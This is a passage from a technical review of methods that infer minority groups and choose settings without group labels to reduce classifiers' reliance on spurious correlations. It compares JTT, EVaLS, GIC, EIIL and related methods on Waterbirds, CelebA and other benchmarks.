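Replacing loss with another measure doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, assign an example to the minority if its features are closer to the average of another class than to the average of its own. In their model of the data, the attribute agrees with the label in a share ρ of examples and is B times as large as the core feature. The rule separates the groups when

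(2ρ − 1)·B² > 1

This is Fazla and Hashemi's condition for the minority loss to rise early in training, with B² as the ratio of the two strengths. If it fails, every example is closest to its own class average and the distance method finds no minority, though a loss ranking would still contain a faint signal. On MultiNLI, the distance method raised worst-group accuracy from 68.1% to 73.1%.

### Several shortcuts at once

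With two spurious attributes, the output of the simple model becomes

f = c·y + s₁·a₁ + s₂·a₂

The table shows the losses when c = 1, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2.

| Misleading attributes | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 0.02 |
| First only | 2 | 0.13 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both | −2 | 2.13 |

The exceptions to either attribute can have a higher loss even if nobody knows about that attribute. Balancing the data, however, requires knowing which attributes to balance. If the groups are defined by the first attribute alone, the second still predicts the label in the balanced set, so a last layer fitted to that set is likely to use it.

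Ghaznavi and colleagues used UrbanCars, whose two spurious attributes are the background and an object beside the car, to compare selecting examples by loss with using group labels. The methods that used group labels had them for only one of the two attributes. Worst-group accuracy, measured over all eight combinations of label, background and object, was 18.7% for ERM, 73.1% for group DRO, 79.6% for deep feature reweighting and 82.1% for EVaLS, which selects by loss. EVaLS beat deep feature reweighting by only 2.5 points, about the size of the variation between runs. Balancing one attribute helped almost as much, so UrbanCars is weak evidence that selecting by loss handles unlabelled shortcuts better.

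They also built Dominoes-CMF, a dataset that separates the methods more clearly. Each image has a photograph of a vehicle or an animal in its top half, and the task is to tell which. The bottom half shows either a handwritten digit or a piece of clothing, colored red or green. Vehicles appear with digits, and animals with clothing, in 75% of cases. The bottom half is red for vehicles and green for animals in 85%, 90% or 95% of cases, depending on the version. For methods that use group labels, the labels specify whether the bottom half is a digit or clothing, but not its color. The table gives worst-group accuracy over all eight groups.

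| Method | 85% color correlation | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.3% | 50.6% | 36.8% |
| Deep feature reweighting (one known attribute) | 70.7% | 60.2% | 42.7% |
| EVaLS-GL (one known attribute) | 70.1% | 63.6% | 48.5% |
| EVaLS (no group labels) | 73.0% | 67.1% | 51.2% |

EVaLS did best in every version, although at 85% its lead was smaller than its standard deviation of 4.8 points. It also did better than EVaLS-GL, which had more information. This may be because validation groups that ignore color can favor a last layer that still depends on color.

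The problem remains largely unsolved. In the 95% version, deep feature reweighting with labels for both attributes reached about 77%, 26 points higher than EVaLS. EVaLS also lowered average accuracy from 95.4% to 77.5%.

The ERM model's accuracy on each group of vehicles suggests why loss helps only partly. In the 95% version, it recognized 99.6% of vehicles with a red digit, 98.1% with red clothing, 63.1% with a green digit and 36.8% with green clothing. If held-out data had the training set's proportions, about 75% of the misclassified vehicles would be green, compared with 5% of all vehicles, and 43% would have clothing, compared with 25%. If a selection combined these errors with an equal number of low-loss vehicles, all with red digits, 38% of the selected vehicles would be green and 21% would have clothing. The color correlation would be much weaker than in the training set, but the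 clothing correlation would be slightly stronger. EVaLS takes the highest losses instead of all errors, so its selections probably include more images in which both attributes mislead the model. Still, the stronger shortcut can dominate the loss ranking and leave the weaker one in place.

Tests on less artificial data give mixed results. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation* used only one attribute to choose settings, then measured worst-group accuracy on groups defined by that attribute and others. The test groups in CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, combine race and gender.

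| Dataset and known attribute | ERM | Class-balanced retraining | Deep feature reweighting | EVaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, race | 41.7% | 71.1% | 63.9% | 73.2% |
| CheXpert, gender | 41.7% | 71.2% | 63.4% | 73.9% |
| CivilComments, mentions of Black people | 48.0% | 62.8% | 66.5% | 59.4% |

On CheXpert, EVaLS beats the method that retrains on the known groups, but balancing the classes gives nearly the same result. On MIMIC-IV, a set of intensive-care records, EVaLS does worse than ERM, scoring 63.8% against 72.1% when race is known. The paper also proves a limit on methods that use known groups. For at least one choice of omitted group, either ERM is a solution of group DRO on the remaining groups, or some group DRO solution does worse than ERM on the omitted group.

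### The same images under a different model

Which examples have high loss also depends on the features a classifier receives and on how it learned to use them. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on frozen image features from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the classifier's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.5%, but its worst-group accuracy was 7.9%.

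The table compares three ways of finding the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set. The image counts follow from the published recall and precision.

| Source of the errors | Recall | Precision | Waterbirds on land found | Images selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training on Waterbirds | 46.4% | 15.6% | 26 | about 167 |
| ERM classifier, as in JTT | 78.6% | 24.1% | 44 | about 183 |
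| Project-Probe-Aggregate | 80.4% | 44.3% | 45 | about 102 |

The ERM errors are about as informative as those in the original JTT experiments, which had higher recall but lower precision. So the basic inference also holds for CLIP, a vision-language model. CLIP can also classify images without further training, by comparing them with descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird", but its errors then include fewer than half of the waterbirds on land. This classifier had not learned from the Waterbirds labels, so its mistakes need not follow the correlation between those labels and the background.

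Project-Probe-Aggregate gets better precision by making the first classifier worse at recognizing birds. CLIP's text encoder turns each class name into a list of numbers that lies in the same space as the image features. If these lists are the rows of a matrix Z, multiplying the image features by

Π = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z

removes the directions that correspond to the class names. A classifier trained on what is left has less information about the bird and has to rely more on the background. Zhu and colleagues prove for linear regression that the weight on the spurious attribute increases if the attribute is positively correlated with what was removed, after accounting for the remaining features. They also correct for class imbalance, which had filled JTT's error set with waterbirds on water. The comparison doesn't show how much of the higher precision comes from each change.

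Better group inference helped much more on CelebA than on Waterbirds. With the same final training step, removing the class directions raised worst-group accuracy from 70.0% to 91.1% on CelebA, but only from 81.6% to 84.3% on Waterbirds. Using true group labels gave 91.5% on CelebA and 86.8% on Waterbirds. Much of the accuracy on Waterbirds is therefore due to the final training step and the settings, which Zhu and colleagues chose by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

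### Why group inference needs extra information

In *ZIN* (2022), Lin, Zhu and colleagues raised a more basic objection to inferring groups. They argued that spurious attributes can't in general be identified from the data alone. For example, suppose that every image contains a colored shape, and that the label agrees with the shape in 90% of images and, independently, with the color in 90%. If the task is to recognize shapes, color is the spurious attribute, and any label that disagrees with the shape is wrong. The reverse is true if the task is to recognize colors. The images and labels are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which feature is spurious.

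Ghaznavi and colleagues accept this argument but say their aim is narrower. They start from a trained model and try to reduce its dependence on the shortcuts it has learned, without identifying spurious attributes in general. In the example, a model that relies on color has high loss on the images whose color disagrees with the label, so a search can find them.

This answers the objection only if the model relies on the wrong feature. If the task is to recognize colors, the high-loss images are mislabelled, and giving them more weight teaches the model to ignore the correct feature. Somebody still has to judge whether the model's main feature is a shortcut. *Let Samples Speak* similarly argues that methods that treat simple features as spurious would fail if the task on Colored MNIST changed from recognizing digits to recognizing colors.

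### Comparing two datasets

A second dataset can supply some of the missing information. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, propose GIC, which compares the training data with a dataset in which the groups appear in different proportions. In Waterbirds, for example, 85% of the birds on water backgrounds in the training set are waterbirds, but only 22% are in the validation set. A feature that truly identifies waterbirds would have the same relation to the label in both sets.

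GIC trains a classifier to predict the spurious attribute, ŷₛ, without labels for it, by minimizing

H(y, ŷₛ) − γ·KL(P_train(y | ŷₛ) ‖ P_comparison(y | ŷₛ))

The first term is the cross-entropy on the training data, which is low when the predicted attribute agrees with the class label. The second term favors an attribute whose relation to the label differs between the two datasets, and γ sets this term's weight. With γ = 0, the method reduces to ordinary ERM. If the comparison data has no class labels, GIC compares the distributions of image features instead.

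Recall for minority examples was above 60% on all four datasets that Han and Zou tested, and above 80% on CelebA and CivilComments. The next table gives worst-group accuracies after retraining on equal numbers of examples from each inferred group, or after Mixup, which blends pairs of examples from different groups.

| Source of groups | Waterbirds, equal groups | CelebA, equal groups | Waterbirds, Mixup | CelebA, Mixup |
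|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM errors | 79.4% | 78.5% | 82.1% | 80.6% |
| GIC | 83.5% | 86.1% | 86.3% | 89.4% |

The CelebA gains are hard to attribute to the comparison between datasets. In the training set, 2.0% of men and 24% of women are blond, compared with 2.2% and 25% in the validation set. The second term should therefore be close to zero for gender, and Han and Zou note that the similarity makes inference difficult. They also used group labels on validation data to decide when to stop training, which may account for some of the gain.

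The groups that GIC infers can differ from the intended ones. Of the CelebA images it assigned to the wrong gender, 91.7% showed women with short hair and the rest showed men with long hair, so the method had partly divided people by hair length. A set balanced by these groups could still contain too few blond men. The same mistakes may help Mixup, because blending images of a long-haired blond woman and a short-haired one also weakens the link between blond hair and a typically female appearance.

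GIC needs a comparison set with a different mix of groups from the training data, which is additional information, although Han and Zou describe the method as needing none. If no such set exists, they suggest making one by resampling the training data according to a model's errors. GIC then depends again on the first model failing on minority-group examples.

### Discovering latent groups through repeated errors

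*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's errors repeatedly to build a tree of classifiers. After the first round of training, the method splits each class into an easy branch, for examples the model classified correctly, and a hard branch, for those it misclassified. It trains a separate output for each branch and can then split the branches again. The final prediction includes both a class and a branch, so a user can see which inferred group the model assigned to a new image.

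The hard branches had a recall of 82% for landbirds on water, 74% for waterbirds on land and 73% for blond men. Precision can be much lower. The easy branch kept only 74% of blond women, and if the other 26% all went to the hard branch, men would make up only about 15% of the blond people there, given the group sizes in the training set. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, with no group labels used for training or choosing settings.

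Garg and colleagues derive the minority's share of the first model's errors under the assumption that its prediction matches the spurious attribute with probability 1 − ε in every group:

minority share = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

For ρ = 0.95, minority examples make up 72% of the errors when ε = 0.02 but only 11% when ε = 0.3. When ε = 0.5, they make up 5%, the same as their share of the data. Repeated splitting therefore can't be expected to find a group whose attribute the first model doesn't use. Garg and colleagues warn that the method fails when minority examples are easy to learn.

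Finding a group also doesn't guarantee better accuracy on it. In one dataset, the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the training set contains only a twentieth of the usual number of 8s. The hard branch captured 71% of the 8s, but worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, about the same as ERM's 93.9%.

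## Choosing settings without group labels

A method that builds its reweighting set without group labels can still depend on them to choose its settings. These settings include the stopping epoch T and upweighting factor λ in Just Train Twice, γ in automatic feature reweighting, the tail size k in EVaLS, and the regularization and training length in all three.

Researchers usually choose these settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final version of every model in its comparison this way, even for methods that otherwise use no group labels. This treats the methods equally, but it doesn't show how well they would work if the groups were unknown.

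### Tuning by average accuracy

Liu and colleagues measured how much three methods depend on these labels. They tuned each method once by average validation accuracy and once by worst-group validation accuracy, with these worst-group test accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned by average | Waterbirds, tuned by worst group | CelebA, tuned by average | CelebA, tuned by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
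| CVaR | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When Just Train Twice is tuned without group labels, its worst-group accuracy falls by 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. Both results are below ERM's (72.6% and 47.2%), although ERM was tuned for worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels.

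Average accuracy is a poor guide because the worst group hardly affects it. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's validation set, so a 40-point gain for them adds less than 0.4 points to the average. Upweighting also lowers accuracy somewhat on the much larger groups, which can easily outweigh that gain. Liu and colleagues found that tuning by average accuracy typically led to weaker regularization and longer training, both of which make it easier to memorize minority examples. When they varied the stopping epoch T from 20 to 100 on Waterbirds, they got high worst-group accuracy only between about 40 and 60.

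Average accuracy works much better for choosing settings when the validation set is balanced. Jo and colleagues used mean validation accuracy to choose settings for the version of optimal-transport reweighting that doesn't use group labels, and lost less than two points on Waterbirds. Minority groups make up half of that validation set, so a 20-point gain on them raises the mean by 10 points. Jo and colleagues suggest that this approach can work when the validation data represent the test distribution. Liu and colleagues used the same dataset, but they probably weighted each group's validation accuracy by its share of the training set, as they did in their reported test averages.

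Tuning by worst-group accuracy doesn't always need many labels. Liu and colleagues repeated their search with smaller validation sets:

| Size of validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The table's caption attributes the drop at one twentieth of the full size to CelebA, but the drop is in the Waterbirds results. At that size, the Waterbirds set has about 60 images, including about seven waterbirds on land. The CelebA set has 993 images but only about nine blond men. An accuracy of 81% measured on nine people has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so the steady CelebA results may be partly due to luck. The best settings may also have been far enough ahead of the others for a rough estimate to identify them.

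### Inferring environments from a trained model

EVaLS chooses its settings by accuracy in inferred environments. This accuracy is informative only if the minority's share differs between the environments. Suppose 6% of blond people are men, and one environment contains 16% men and the other 2%. Ghaznavi and colleagues measured this 14-point difference on CelebA, but the other numbers are invented.

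| | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women | Whole class | Environment with 16% men | Environment with 2% men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 92% | 89.5% | 85.3% | 91.2% |
| Model B | 85% | 88% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 87.9% |

Model A is more accurate on the whole class, but model B scores 2.2 points higher when each model is judged by the lower of its two environment accuracies. This advantage is small even though model B is 35 points more accurate on men, and it disappears when the environments barely differ, as on the text datasets. The example also assumes that a model is equally accurate on a group's members in both environments.

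Ghaznavi and colleagues find the environments with environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel proposed in 2021. It builds on invariant risk minimization, a training method that looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment. One way to test this is to multiply the model's outputs by a number w. If the classifier is optimal in an environment, changing w slightly from 1 can't reduce the loss there, so the derivative of the loss with respect to w is zero. EIIL keeps the model fixed and looks for environments that fail this test as badly as possible:

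1. Run a trained ERM model Φ on the N examples set aside for choosing settings.
2. Give each example i a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to environment e, where e is 1 or 2.
3. Compute the weighted loss of each environment, R_e(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e)·ℓ(w·Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ).
4. Adjust the probabilities to make the derivatives as large as possible in absolute value:

   maximize over q: |dR_e(w)/dw| at w = 1

5. Assign each example to its more probable environment, then divide each environment by class.

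A dataset with two classes has four environments. EVaLS keeps the last layer with the highest worst-environment accuracy, which is Ghaznavi and colleagues' term for a layer's lowest accuracy across the environments.

The two-input model shows why the search can separate groups. For an example with margin m and probability p of the correct class, the derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the scale of the outputs is −m(1 − p). With c = 1 and s = 2, this is −0.14 for a majority example and +0.73 for a minority example, so more confident outputs would reduce the majority's loss and increase the minority's. The two derivatives partly cancel in a mixed environment, so separating the groups increases the objective.

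### Inferred environments, random classifiers and errors

Ghaznavi and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of dividing the validation data. Error splitting divides each class into the examples that the ERM model classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. Random-classifier splitting does the same, but with random weights in the last layer. The table gives EVaLS's worst-group accuracy with each method.

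| Source of environments | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 88.4% ± 3.1 | 85.3% ± 0.4 | 82.1% ± 0.9 |
| Random classifier | 88.7% ± 1.0 | 78.1% ± 5.1 | 82.4% ± 3.2 |
| ERM errors | 82.1% ± 1.2 | 48.4% ± 11.6 | 79.2% ± 2.9 |

A random classifier can work because minority and majority images have different features, which even random weights can partly separate. How well they separate them depends on which weights are drawn, and Ghaznavi and colleagues warn that the results may vary widely.

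Error splitting fails on CelebA, where it does about as well as the original ERM model (47.4%). Ghaznavi and colleagues attribute this to noisy labels and corrupted images, which can dominate the errors. A last layer scores well on mislabelled people by classifying them wrongly, so selecting for accuracy on the errors can favor a bad model. The drop in average accuracy from 89.4% with EIIL to 69.5% with error splitting fits this explanation. However, the errors would be a poor substitute for the minority group even with correct labels, because the logit means and spreads given earlier imply that about 82% of the misclassified blond people are women.

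The large difference between EIIL and error splitting is surprising because EIIL's objective leads to the same split. The derivative −m(1 − p) is positive for every misclassified example and negative for every correctly classified example. With two classes, the combined size of the two environments' derivatives is therefore greatest when one environment contains all the errors and the other contains the rest.

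In practice, EIIL seems to stop short of this optimum. Based on the measured logits, error splitting would make the minority's share of landbirds differ by about 53 percentage points between environments, but it differed by only 17 points between EIIL's environments. A correctly classified example with a margin of 10 has a derivative of −0.0005, so its assignment would hardly move from its starting value. Ghaznavi and colleagues ran the search for 20,000 steps on every dataset. If stopping early keeps the noisy examples from being isolated in one environment, the number of steps is another setting that can affect the result.

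### Other methods with the same selection rule

Ghaznavi and colleagues also used EIIL's environments to choose settings for deep feature reweighting and automatic feature reweighting (AFR). The table compares these results with those from tuning with true group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds, true groups | Waterbirds, inferred | CelebA, true groups | CelebA, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9% | 92.2% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
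| AFR | 90.4% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 72.5% |
| EVaLS | 89.4% | 88.4% | 84.6% | 85.3% |

The paper describes EVaLS as better than both other methods under this rule, but in its table deep feature reweighting does better on both datasets, though by a negligible margin on CelebA. Deep feature reweighting still uses true group labels to build its reweighting set, so all of its candidates come from balanced data. This may be why its performance drops so little when the selection rule is less accurate.

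AFR loses 8 to 10 points. Its results with true groups come from the original paper, so differences in implementation could explain some of the loss. But when Pan and colleagues reran AFR on CelebA and tuned it with group labels, they came close to the original result, which suggests that the selection rule causes most of the drop on that dataset.

EVaLS itself depends on the rule. In the rerun described earlier, choosing its settings by accuracy on the worst class instead lowered its score on CelebA by 27 points. XRM is another option without group labels. It infers groups and then trains with group DRO. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of published results, XRM reached 88.1% on Waterbirds, 89.1% on CelebA and 72.2% on CivilComments.

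### Choosing a network after retraining its last layer

ProME, the method of Wang and colleagues, changes when selection takes place. Its first stage needs no group labels on the training data. It measures how much closer each example's features are to its own class's average than to the other class's, then splits the training data at the median. Training then continues with a penalty on differences in loss between the two halves. This split infers groups only coarsely. In Waterbirds, the minority groups make up 5% of the training images, so they can make up at most 10% of either half.

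The second stage fits a last layer h_t to each saved copy θ_t of the network, using group-balanced validation data, and selects the copy

t* = argmax over t of WGA_val(h_t ∘ θ_t)

where WGA_val is worst-group accuracy on the validation data. Choosing before the last layer is retrained can give a different answer. In a test of four training variants on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before retraining and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterward. The highest final result came from a variant that split the data by loss instead of distance. On CelebA, choosing among several retrained copies gave 89.3%, compared with 86.9% for a single copy.

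ProME relies heavily on labelled validation data. With the features held fixed, fitting the last layer to group-balanced training data instead of validation data lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.5% to 73.8% on Waterbirds and from 89.4% to 87.6% on CelebA. Wang and colleagues link the larger drop on Waterbirds to the size of its smallest training group, which has 56 examples, compared with 1,387 on CelebA. The rule also ranks each last layer on the validation data used to fit it, which could favor layers that overfit.

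### When validation data contain few minority examples

Group labels can't make selection reliable if there are too few minority examples to label. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested five correction methods on small image datasets. In most of these datasets, each minority group had eight of the 800 training images and two of the 200 validation images. The methods included group DRO and deep feature reweighting, but none of the five selects examples by loss.

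Average validation accuracy was badly misleading on tissue images from two hospitals, where the hospital's typical coloring predicted cancer. An ERM model had 99.0% accuracy on the validation set, but only 55.3% on a balanced test set and 9.2% on the worst group in that set.

Delzer and Bender therefore selected most of the corrected models by the average of the four group accuracies. But accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. P-ClArC, one of the methods, removes the direction in a network's features that corresponds to the spurious attribute. On one version of the CelebA hair-color task, removing it after the first layer gave the highest validation accuracy, but test accuracy was highest after the sixth.

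They also repeated the tests with group labels inferred by clustering maps of the features behind each prediction. The clustering gave usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions. On a task with smiling faces and a watermark as the spurious attribute, only 20% of the images assigned to one minority group belonged there. Another method, RR-ClArC, penalizes a network's sensitivity to the spurious attribute. Its average group accuracy on this task fell from 68.7% with true labels to 57.0% with inferred ones.

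Most of that drop in performance came from model selection. Another candidate trained with the inferred labels would have done about as well on the test set as the best model with true labels, but errors in the validation labels led to a worse choice. Loss-based methods that use inferred groups for tuning can have the same problem.

With very little data, worst-group accuracy may not be the best criterion. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), which studies learning across many groups, compared tuning by overall loss with tuning by worst-group loss. Tuning by worst-group loss helped the worst group with 26,000 training points per run but was unreliable with 260, so the paper recommends overall loss when data are limited. This is consistent with the results of Liu and colleagues, because a noisy estimate can still be useful when candidates differ by 40 points, as they did on CelebA, but not when they differ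 by two or three.

### Checks without group labels and with a small audit

Without group labels, a practitioner can still check whether a selection is plausible. Comparing training and held-out losses shows whether the network has memorized its training data. Looking at the highest-loss images in each class can reveal wrong labels, damaged images or a shared background. A practitioner can also repeat the selection with EIIL and several random classifiers. If the selected settings differ greatly, worst-environment accuracy is not a safe guide, although agreement doesn't prove that the choice is good.

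An expert can also test what a model relies on. CFKD alters each image just enough to change the model's prediction, and an expert then judges whether the class has really changed. If only the background is different, the model was relying on the background. The share of alterations that do change the class can be used to choose a model without group labels. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of Delzer and Bender's nine comparisons, but the expert in these experiments was another network trained on balanced data, so the results assume a very reliable expert.

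None of these checks measures worst-group accuracy. To measure it, someone has to decide which attribute matters and label it in a sample of held-out data. Labelling the highest-loss examples shows how many are minority examples and how many are mislabelled. But these are the hardest members of each group, so accuracy on them would underestimate the group's accuracy. Measuring group accuracy requires a random sample, which may have to be large when the group is rare. For example, about 830 randomly chosen blond people from CelebA would include 50 blond men.

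If a model's true accuracy on a group is a, the standard error of an estimate from n examples is √(a(1 − a)/n). For an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 28 percentage points with two examples, 6 with 50 and 3 with 200. An audit with 50 blond men could easily distinguish the two versions of Just Train Twice, whose accuracies are 40.6% and 81.1%, but it couldn't reliably distinguish AFR at 82.0% from EVaLS at 85.3%.
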